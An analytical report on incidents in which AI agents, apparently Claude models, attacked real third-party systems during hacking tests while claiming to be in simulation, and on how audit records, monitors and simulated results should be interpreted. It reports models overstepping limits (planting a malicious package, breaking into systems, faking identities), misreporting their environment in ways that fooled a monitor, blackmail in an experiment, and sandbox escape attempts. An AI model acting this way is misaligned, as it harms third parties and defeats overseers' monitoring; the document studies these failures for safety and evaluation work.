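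Other organisations have mostly announced plans rather than rules. On August 4, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Irregular says it is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

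Standards for agent records in general are also still in draft. Zhao cites a September draft from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group that requires audit records to be tamper-evident, and objects that no field in a record can reveal an event that was never recorded. Zhao proposes that standards bodies ask each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The shop's payment service already keeps a second record of every refund, so the shop only has to schedule the comparison.

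## Why the agent's own account cannot settle whether a run was live

Agents often state where they are running in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. A reviewer with only the transcript may have little other evidence. In the Mythos 5 run, those statements were wrong and misled both an automated monitor and the people who first read them.

### A monitor that read the reasoning

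Anthropic uses an offline monitor to review transcripts after the actions in them have taken effect. A Claude Opus 4.8 model looks for dangerous behaviour, and a second stage filters what it flags. The monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation made the attack look permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

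If the 1% covers the whole run, it is still about 19 actions, and one flag can prompt a person to start reading. But Anthropic judges that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

The internal research model's run is a counterexample, because removing the reasoning from its transcript would have removed the evidence of harm. The monitor would have flagged the run, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The tool calls and results did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they gave little sign that anyone had been harmed.

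So it is unsafe to always read the reasoning or to always remove it. A company could run the monitor both ways and have a person review any run that either pass flags. That would have caught both incidents and the Opus 4.7 one, where the ordinary monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor without the reasoning flags attacks in a properly sealed test. If it flags those just as often, the 50% shows only that it recognised an attack, which a security test is supposed to contain. The tool calls could look the same whether the package registry was real or a good copy.

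### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Mythos 5 considered that its environment might be real, noting at action 81 that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic gave two of the model's reasons in July. The model did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data end some time before people use it, so it can mistake a correct date for a false one.

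Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the run itself, the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1.1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (Three cases at 1.1% implies about 270 actions, so the comparison can't have covered all 1,881.)

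Some of this gap is reasonable. The copies did not have the misleading prompt, and anyone who trusted it should have discounted a single realistic output. The question is how long the discount should last. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After n independent outputs, the odds that the internet was real would be:

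real : simulated = 2ⁿ : 99

After one output, the odds that the run is real are 2 to 99, so "simulated" is still more likely. After seven, they are 128 to 99, so "real" is more likely, and Mythos 5 saw far more than seven outputs. The calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the outputs weren't independent and a very good simulation would make all of them look real at once. But the model's plan also involved looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which few designers of a hacking exercise would have provided for. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

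An agent can test its environment at length and still give a wrong account of it, as the research model did. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens investigating whether it was in a simulation and found mixed evidence, including genuine certificates and a suspiciously fast reply. It labelled 31% of this evidence as real, whereas a separate copy that saw each piece alone labelled 66% that way. When the researchers replayed this stretch of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

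#### Asking the agent directly

If an investigator had questioned the agent during the Mythos 5 run, her conclusion would have depended on when she asked, even though the run's actual environment stayed the same throughout. Anthropic tested this by cutting the transcript off at many points, inserting a question from a person and recording the reply. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, near action 1,400. It rose again to about 40% after the software compacted the transcript for the second time, replacing older text with a summary.

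The answer would also have depended on how she asked. Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that no operator would read. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when challenged instead of stopping. Anthropic lists sensitivity to wording among the method's main limits, because a general question such as "What's going on?" often brought a different answer from a pointed one about the internet.

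#### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests a model's behavior without relying on its self-report. A researcher edits the transcript at a chosen point, runs the model again from there, and has another model judge whether the first model still takes the harmful action. Anthropic did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. The edits added details such as genuine or fake certificate information.

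At action 67, adding signs of a real system raised how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. The model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as without those signs. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in between about 74% and 89% of runs, whichever evidence the researchers added. The model's statements about its environment were therefore a poor guide to its actions.

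Mythos 5 did act differently when it was told more plainly that the host was real. The researchers added one line to a tool output, saying that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is the best evidence that the difference between real and simulated affected what Mythos 5 did. Nothing less explicit was enough, which Anthropic acknowledges is worrying.

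Anthropic warns that its edits and simulated tool replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The reruns also kept the earlier part of the transcript, so some of the misconduct may have continued what was already there.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still unsure when the agent in its own incident had understood that its actions were real, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. AISI (2026) returned to the question in October with an investigation of the alignment failures behind the incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 continued even when AISI told it that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked, the model often agreed that proceeding would cause harm, and then proceeded. Punto Informatico's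 *Claude Mythos 5* adds that telling the model about the target did not lower the rate of attacks. These findings may not carry over to other situations.

The two findings are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's line described a network connection and closed off one route to a package registry, whereas AISI's information was about a person whose approval the model was trying to get. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, so a real target was consistent with the set-up. Either difference might explain why the results differ. For a safety case, the AISI finding should carry more weight, because one clear warning that fails shows that warnings are not a dependable control.

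#### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it produces its text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

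The effects are small, and the first tool can produce false statements. Its output also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but the model was arguing that it could continue, so this may only be a fair summary of the text. Anthropic says the results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down. They are too uncertain for an auditor to use as evidence of where a run took place.

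### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as real and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic stopped the transcript and asked whether the target was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. Asked what the system was, it gave the highest probability, 47% on average, to a real company that had an arrangement with the exercise's organisers, although no such arrangement existed.

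The researchers tested the two beliefs separately. They added either a cue that the target was real or a cue that the model lacked permission, and measured how often it went on to act against the company:

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
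| A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had little effect on this model's behavior, as one would expect since it already accepted that, but evidence about permission had a large effect. Correctly recognizing that the run was live would not have prevented this model's attack, and a reviewer who checked only whether the agent knew its target was real would have missed the mistake.

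The model's account of its permission was no more stable than Mythos 5's account of its environment. In reruns, doubts about ownership or authorization appeared in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had none. A model may answer a leading question partly to agree with the person asking. Auditors should therefore rely on the operator's records, which can show whether anyone authorized the action.

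The early version of Opus 4.6 never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but 87% of that reasoning described the attacks as aimed at machines belonging to the exercise. When asked about the machines, it said 79% of the time that the organisers had built them and 21% of the time that they were real systems taking part. It never gave the correct answer, that they most likely belonged to an unrelated third party.

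All four models had the same false prompt and an open connection, but one described its environment as a simulated internet, another as a sealed replica, a third as a real company's contribution to the exercise, and the fourth as a set of exercise machines. If audit records had taken their environment field from the agents, they would have contained four different descriptions of the same configuration error.

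### How Anthropic revised its reading

In July, Anthropic took the models' statements largely at face value. It thought the models had believed a misleading prompt, "arguably reasonably", and done what the exercise asked, so it blamed the incidents mainly on operations. It still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, whatever the model believed, and noted that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising a production system.

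Within a week, Help Net Security repeated that explanation, reporting that Claude had "reasonably assumed" that the real systems were part of its exercise. Readers could not check this because the first transcript was not yet public.

By September 9, Anthropic had come to see the models' reasoning as biased and their conduct as reckless, and it regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose quickly, which limited its first analysis.

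The September reading is better supported because it draws on what the models did when the evidence changed, but it does not show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Momentum may be part of the explanation. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns at first, but in only 55% after a single turn. A model that soon resumes what it was doing might also resume its old description of the environment, without intending to deceive.

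Anthropic's models graded most of the results, and its staff could not check every grade by hand. The company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. METR's investigation may eventually provide an outside assessment of what the models believed.

Whichever reading is right, the actual environment was the open internet. If the label on these runs never depended on what the agent believed, an auditor can correct it before the dispute about that belief is settled. The agent's statements still belong in the record, attributed to the agent, as evidence of how it justified its actions.

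### Evaluation awareness can push behaviour either way

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers worry that a model that behaves well when it notices a test may behave differently in deployment. In an experiment reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 managed email at an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the instructions asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

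The Claude incidents point in the opposite direction. Anthropic later rebuilt parts of them in simulation, and in every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it claimed that at least part of the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also took severely harmful actions only when they stated that the environment was simulated.

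The two patterns are compatible if believing it is in a test gives a model two reasons to change its behaviour. A model that expects to be judged has reason to avoid blackmail, while one that thinks its targets are stand-ins has reason to think attacking them is harmless, especially when the exercise asks for attacks. Nobody can therefore correct a test result by assuming that awareness always makes models look safer. Both patterns also rest on what the models wrote, which may be unreliable. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers sorted runs by the model's own statement instead of assigning it a belief, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the blackmail.

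Training may have made agents quick to conclude that they are in a simulation. Developers train them largely on imitation websites and applications, where that conclusion is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive acts because it believed they were simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card after reasoning that it was in a sandbox. The rate fell during training, so Anthropic does not think training consistently rewarded the habit, but it suspects that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

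Models' awareness of being evaluated also makes it hard to tell whether newer ones have improved. In September, Anthropic hypothesised that better training explained a decline in biased reasoning. As evidence, it compared the final Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), the released model had a median score of 4 and the other version 2. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, which a model might recognise as such. In October, XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic itself points out that a model is right to call its rebuilt scenarios simulated, and that the messages from supposed humans, which a language model wrote, can read that way.

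### What to tell the agent

The argument for withholding the label is that a test should show how an agent behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. A shop that tells its refund agent that the customers are invented may learn little about how the agent treats real ones. Withholding the label is also easier to defend than making a false statement, since the agent can act on its instructions without being wrong about anything.

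The reason to give an agent accurate information is that isolation can fail. An agent that knows which systems it may touch has at least one reason to stop when it reaches another. In July, Anthropic thought the models might have acted differently if the prompt had told them that they did have internet access. Giving an agent this information conflicts less than it may seem to with keeping a test realistic, because an operator can say which systems the agent may use without saying whether they are copies.

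| What the operator tells the agent | While isolation holds | If isolation fails |
|---|---|---|
| "You are in a simulation with no internet access" | True, but the agent may act as if nothing matters | False, and gives the agent an excuse to treat real systems as stand-ins |
| Nothing about the environment or its limits | The agent may behave more realistically | The agent has no stated limit to follow |
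| "Use only these systems. Do not access the internet" | The agent may behave more realistically, within known limits | Still valid |

The last option, a list of permitted systems, suits most tests. Deployed agents also need limits on what they may use, so the list does not by itself reveal a test. In a hacking exercise, however, it can give away the target, and finding the target may be part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator can then list a range of addresses instead of a single machine.

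The operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely, which is good evidence for stating limits explicitly. The effect of reminders on Mythos 5 faded, which suggests repeating those limits. Software could restate the scope whenever an agent is about to contact a system it has not used before. The evaluator would then be measuring the agent with reminders, and should either deploy it with them too or report the difference.

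Agents also need a permitted way to stop. Permission to end a broken task reliably got the research model to stop when given soon after its target shut down. In reruns that began while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission apparently works better before the agent starts looking for another way forward.

AISI's experience shows that none of this is as reliable as closing the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, although the prompt had named the networks in scope. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Its October investigation concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

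False statements can also do harm over the longer term. If operators often tell agents that real systems are simulated, or that simulated customers are real, agents may learn to discount such statements. The line that stopped Mythos 5's upload worked only because the model accepted it. Testers can usually get realism by saying nothing about the environment, and can reserve false statements for experiments that need them.

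### A label the agent never sees

Withholding the label from the agent does not mean leaving it out of the record. The launcher, the program that starts the run, can send the instructions to the agent and write the environment to a separate store for which the agent has no credentials. For a properly isolated test of the refund agent, part of the record might look like this:

```
{"entry": 1, "written": "2026-11-12T10:00:00Z", "run": "r-207", "type": "run_start",
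  "intended_environment": ["simulated", "test plan"],
  "stated_environment":   ["not stated", "prompt store"],
  "stated_scope":         ["refunds on orders 5001 to 5040 only", "prompt store"],
  "actual_environment":   ["simulated", "key and path check"],
  "credential_type":      ["test", "key program"]}

{"entry": 9, "written": "2026-11-12T10:06:41Z", "run": "r-207", "type": "agent_claim",
  "claim":  ["these look like real customers", "agent"],
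  "source": "chain of thought"}
```

The agent receives only the scope. Its claim about the customers is wrong, but the claim is recorded in a separate entry that lists the agent as the writer, so it cannot overwrite the environment field. A reader can see both what the agent wrote and what the shop measured.

The agent can still discover the run's label from clues in its environment. A test key that starts with "sk_test_" reveals the label to any agent that can read the settings file, so the program that attaches the key should store it where the agent can't read it. Server names, error messages and customers who all joined on the same day can also reveal the label. The shop should save the agent's remarks about such clues because they help explain its behaviour and show the testers what to fix.

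A monitor can receive a label saying whether the run is simulated or live even when the agent doesn't, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims. But the label must come from a measurement. If Anthropic had told its monitor that the run was "simulated" because that was the intended environment, the monitor would have had a second wrong reason to excuse Mythos 5. If nobody has checked whether a run is live, the monitor should receive the label "unknown" and treat outside effects as possible.

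With enough labelled runs, the shop could also measure how well its agent's claims distinguish simulated runs from live ones. Suppose it has 900 simulated runs and 100 live ones, and the agent writes "this is a test" in 90% of the simulated runs and 80% of the live ones. The agent makes the claim in 810 simulated runs and 80 live ones, so 91% of the runs with the claim are simulated. Since 90% of all the runs are simulated, the claim adds almost no information. If the agent made the claim in only 5% of the live runs, 810 of the 815 runs with the claim would be simulated, or more than 99%. Even then, the agent would have called five live runs tests, and the shop would need a fresh count whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

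## When simulated results can support claims about deployment

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that a simulated drone had "killed" its operator. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked the operator because he sometimes vetoed a strike. The story spread around the world after the Society published a summary of the conference. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

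A reader who missed the word "simulated" would have believed that someone had died, and even a careful reader would have believed that a simulation had been run. Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible, and a thought experiment is a reasonable way to argue that something could happen. But it can't establish how often that would happen, because there are no runs to count. Anyone who had asked for a run's identifier would have learned that there was no run.

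A simulated result is easier to misread when it comes with a number. In September 2026 AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that nobody had asked the model for the attack, OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and the attack took place entirely in simulation.

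The 29.2% figure shows that Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack companies in AISI's simulated set-up. Without the words "in full simulation", readers could think that Astra attacked real companies in more than a quarter of its runs. That misreading is more likely because in July AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Listing both figures under "AISI tests" would make it look as if live attacks had more than tripled.

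### Pooled rates

Readers can also mistake simulated results for live ones when a report combines the two. Suppose the shop's refund agent has completed 9,000 sandbox runs, all against stand-ins, and 1,000 live runs. It broke the refund policy in 9 of the sandbox runs (0.1%) and 20 of the live ones (2%). The shop reports 29 violations in 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.29%, which is about a seventh of the live rate.

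The combined rate is a weighted average:

p = (n_sim × p_sim + n_live × p_live) / (n_sim + n_live)

Here n is the number of runs of each kind and p is their violation rate. The shop decides how many simulations to run, so it also decides the weights. If it ran another 90,000 simulations with the same violation rate, the combined rate would fall to 0.12% without any change in how the agent treated customers.

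Pooling can even make a better agent look worse. Suppose a new version completes 5,000 simulated runs with 3 violations (0.06%) and 5,000 live runs with 50 (1%). Both rates are lower than the old version's, and the live rate has halved, but the pooled rate is 0.53%, nearly double the old version's.

The remedy is to give each kind of run its own count, denominator and confidence interval. These 95% intervals for the old version use Wilson's method, which suits small counts:

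| Runs | Violations | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 simulated | 9 | 0.10% | 0.05% to 0.19% |
| 1,000 live | 20 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 pooled | 29 | 0.29% | 0.20% to 0.42% |

The pooled interval overlaps neither of the other two, although its narrowness makes the figure look reliable. Runs whose environment is unknown need their own row. A "deny" record from a live run in observe mode counts as a live violation, because the control let the action through.

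Separate rows also show when there is too little live evidence. If the shop had 100 live runs with no violations, the true live violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. Combining those runs with 9,000 clean simulated ones would hide that uncertainty.

*From Evidence to Effect* (2026), a study of how agents' authority takes effect, is a good model for keeping different kinds of evidence separate. It lists each kind with its own unit and count, including 392 contract checks across seven implementations and 24 executions on a live runtime in which authority changed partway through. A combined total of 416 "tests" would consist mostly of contract checks.

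A confidence interval from a simulation reflects only random variation between runs. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) uses 12,000 simulations of agent fleets at three invented healthcare organisations, because there was no data yet from real fleets under its proposed governance scheme. Probability distributions determined which events occurred in each run. The paper proposes checking whether the averages change between 250 and 1,000 runs, which would show whether the results had stabilised but not whether the probabilities were right. It sensibly presents its results as an analysis of early adoption, not a long-term forecast.

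### Checking simulated passes against a real home

Measuring how far a simulation differs from reality requires running the same test in both. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for smart-home devices by sending matching commands to a simulator and to real lights in a home, where they used a camera to observe the result. They counted the camera's evidence only after a check showed that it could distinguish a lit lamp from a dark one. If it couldn't, they recorded an abstention, so missing evidence never counted as agreement.

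Their main measure is the false clearance risk:

FCR = P(fails in deployment | passes in simulation)

The simulator passed all 240 trials in the main set of light tests. Whether those passes held in the real home depended on what the researchers checked:

| Check in the real home | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| Completion, as first reported | 240 |
| The light's reported state at a set moment after the command | 20 |
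| The light itself at that moment, seen by the camera | 42 |
| The light after it had settled | 0 |

The 42 failures the camera caught lasted less than a second, and most people would not care that a lamp took a moment to turn off. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because such failures are harmless. They are more concerned about a space heater on a smart plug, where there may be nothing to check whether the heater is really off.

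The simulator's results were therefore always correct for the light's settled state but not for the first report of completion, which they always got wrong. "The agent passed" is too vague to apply to deployment because it omits what passed and when. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) similarly treats a tool's success message in business software as evidence of communication, not of an authorised transaction or a physical effect.

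Adding a second simulator did not help. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with stored results from 160 of the physical trials, and the two never disagreed on a case that both could judge. Two simulators can therefore make the same errors. Requiring both to pass appeared to reduce the camera-confirmed false clearance risk from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but the drop came from leaving out 40 trials, because the second simulator's clock was too coarse for the shortest delay.

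Zhan and colleagues could partly predict which clearances would fail. For each type of check, they estimated the risk from earlier trials as (k + ½) / (n + 1), where n is the number of clearances and k the number that failed. They fixed these estimates before testing a new path, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. In all eleven test sessions, the estimates had a smaller squared error than a baseline that ignored the type of check, but a lookup table of each device's past delays did better in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. These clearances also came from home-automation software with virtual devices instead of the main simulator, and all 132 trials took place in one home.

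At two other sites, the researchers found no false clearances in any check they could make. The relays there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it, and the cameras were too slow to judge the shortest delays. So an auditor can reuse the method, but cannot treat 17.5% as the usual gap between simulation and reality.

The main light tests followed a fixed plan, with no agent choosing the actions. When a planning agent chose them instead, the camera recorded 12 failures in 32 simulated passes. Two custom agents followed the planned scenarios in only 52% to 88% of simulated runs, depending on the configuration, so many of their runs had no proper match in the real home. An agent that departs from the plan may therefore not produce the comparable runs needed to test whether its simulated results carry over.

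### Simulated customers and tools

A simulated refund run needs simulated customers as well as a simulated payment service, and either can distort the result. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) tests whether added rules improve agents' work. In its local trials of care-management tasks, an unfunded credential for the simulator kept every score at about 0.27. With a funded credential, the baseline score was about 0.94 in a six-task comparison using a frontier model. Anyone who had accepted the early scores would have blamed the agent for a fault in the test setup.

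The simulated patients caused a less obvious problem. On some tasks, a patient might consent in one run and refuse in the next, and whether the agent passed depended on the answer. With one run per task, a higher score could come from better rules or from a more agreeable patient. The researchers call these results exploratory and say the tests need either fixed consent or repeated runs. The shop would have the same problem if its simulated customers sometimes accepted store credit and sometimes demanded cash.

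Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a more careful simulation, for an agent that handles refunds and complaints on a food-delivery platform. The simulated customer knows only what a real one could have seen, so it can't give away the answer. A refund exists only if the simulated business system has executed it, whatever the agent tells the customer. Jiang and colleagues ran six versions of their model through the same 559 cases, and each version also served real customers alongside the established model, GPT-5.4:

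| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad cases found in simulated conversations | Real customers' satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 4.57 points lower |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 8.02 points lower |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 4.87 points lower |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 3.13 points lower |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 0.34 points higher |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 1.73 points higher |

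Across the series, the simulated scores and customer satisfaction both improved. But V1 did better than V0 on both simulated measures while its satisfaction gap widened, and V5 had the best satisfaction result although it passed fewer cases than V3 or V4. There were few real ratings, the small leads of V4 and V5 are not statistically significant, and the software around the models also changed between versions. The table is still a good reason not to treat a one-point gain in simulation as a gain with customers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how faithful their simulator is.

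A low violation rate can also mislead. One discarded variant had a bad-case rate of 1.88%, slightly below V5's, because it handed conversations to a human in the first turn and so made few decisions that could be wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the cases. The shop should therefore report how much work its agent completed as well as how often it broke the rules.

Simulated failures are often more useful than simulated passes. ToolEmu is a sandbox in which a language model imitates the tools, and its developers checked whether simulated failures could plausibly happen in reality. A plausible failure gives engineers something to fix even if nobody knows how common it is, but a pass is reassuring only if the simulator included everything that might have caused a failure.

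### Execution mode and evidential standing

Zhong and colleagues require both live and replayed runs in their benchmarking suite to pass the same checks on their records before entering the published results. They do not assume that live runs are good evidence and simulated ones are poor. They excluded 271 runs under stress conditions because the runs lacked the labels needed to support a decision.

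This is right, because a live refund with half its transcript missing may prove very little, while a well-documented replay can settle a narrow question. But a run that passes the checks is not relevant to every claim. The suite's web runs averaged about 7 seconds live and 6 milliseconds in replay, so even a perfect replay record would not show how long customers wait.

The mode can also change which option a team chooses. Zhong and colleagues compared two controllers for managing test runs. One discards invalid or outdated samples, and the other adjusts the workload when a queue builds up. Under clean conditions, the first scored about 0.052 and the second 0.045. Under moderate live stress, the first scored 0.035 and the second 0.045. The order reversed in all 12 comparisons, so a team that tested only under clean conditions would have chosen the controller that did worse under stress. The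 researchers keep these results separate from their main 930 rows.

Jiang and colleagues go further and limit the conclusion that each stage of their evaluation supports:

| Kind of run | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Simulation test | The share of these cases that the model passed, under this version of the company's policy |
| Inspection of the simulated conversations | How often reviewers confirmed a bad decision in those conversations |
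| Service to real customers beside the established model | How customers rated the two models during the same period |

The simulation results also fall into three tiers, each supporting a different conclusion. Even the results labelled "live" in this scheme come from simulation, so a reader can't tell from the label whether real customers were involved.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, ranks tests in ascending order from stored data through replay, sandbox and shadow runs to a limited trial in production. It limits each claim to the highest level tested. A shadow run, for example, can show that an agent diagnoses live incidents correctly, but not that its repairs would work, because the agent makes none. The lower levels are still needed, because a small production trial may never encounter a rare fault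 that a sandbox can create on demand. However, injected faults differ from the gradual or overlapping ones that occur in real services.

A ladder has only one dimension, and a test can be strong in one respect and useless in another. Singh and colleagues grade evidence on fifteen dimensions, from "absent" through "weak" and "moderate" to "strong". A claim's grade can be no higher than that of its weakest necessary support:

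L(D) = min e(d), over every dimension d that claim D needs

They apply this to agents tested on imitation websites and tools. Such tests can provide strong evidence on observability and reproducibility. But they grade a claim that the agent is safe with real accounts as "absent" if it rests on these tests, because there is no evidence that anything would contain the agent there. The tests can support only the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the authority it had in the sandbox.

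Two of the fifteen dimensions matter most to an auditor who has a simulated result and a set of approvals. Evidence of transfer means a measured comparison between sandbox and deployment, including how much performance drops. Governance evidence means risk records, approvals and audit trails. Singh and colleagues warn against replacing technical validation with paperwork, and under their rule a perfect approval trail can't make up for weak evidence of transfer. None of the sandbox families they reviewed was rated "strong" on evidence of transfer.

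The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and taking the minimum is crude because it ignores how much stronger the other evidence is. Singh and colleagues also point out that strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. The rule still works well as a limit on what an auditor may write. Under it, another 90,000 simulated refunds would not help the shop, but a modest comparison with live refunds might.

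### Anthropic's rebuilt scenario

After its models attacked real organisations, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as a simulation and tested eight models in it. Each model was given a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted actions such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system as severely harmful.

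Anthropic gives the number of runs as 150 without saying whether that is for each model, but it probably is. If the three models had shared 150 runs equally, each would have had 50, and 50 runs can only produce even percentages, not 31% or 33%. With 150 runs each, the 95% intervals are about 75% to 87% for Mythos 5, 24% to 39% for Opus 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Chance could easily explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not the difference between either of them and Mythos 5.

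None of these figures estimates how often a model would cause harm in use. An automated tester ran the scenario and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The models' belief that the setting was fake, which was correct here, may have raised them too. Anthropic also doesn't know how often an impossible task or unclear authorisation arises in real work, and that frequency matters at least as much as the measured rate:

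harm rate in use = P(such a situation arises) × P(harm | such a situation arises)

Even if the 31% for Opus 5 carried over exactly to deployment, the rate would be about 3 in 10,000 tasks if such situations arose once in a thousand tasks, and about 3 in a million if they arose once in a hundred thousand. These estimates exclude harm in other situations. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That does not contradict the 82%, because Irregular's figure covers many models and tasks, while every run in Anthropic's scenario began with a task that had no permitted solution.

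The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates because all of them faced the same kind of test, but a different test can rank them differently. In separate tests that the models could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs, more than Mythos 5 did, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. Yet Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, compared with 27% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is also wary of exact rankings because the results depend on how it built the automated tester.

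Anthropic also gave the newer models transcripts of the real incidents, cut off just before a harmful step, and recorded their next turn. With the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to continue every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. With the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, and Mythos 5 declined about 38% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did well on both. These results give some support from outside the rebuilt scenario to the claim that newer models behave better, but whether Opus 5 does depends on the situation.

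Interpreting a simulated rate of zero takes just as much care. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The variant's result shows that the scenario could detect the behaviour, but the production models might still do it in a longer run with many agents, which is how the real attack happened.

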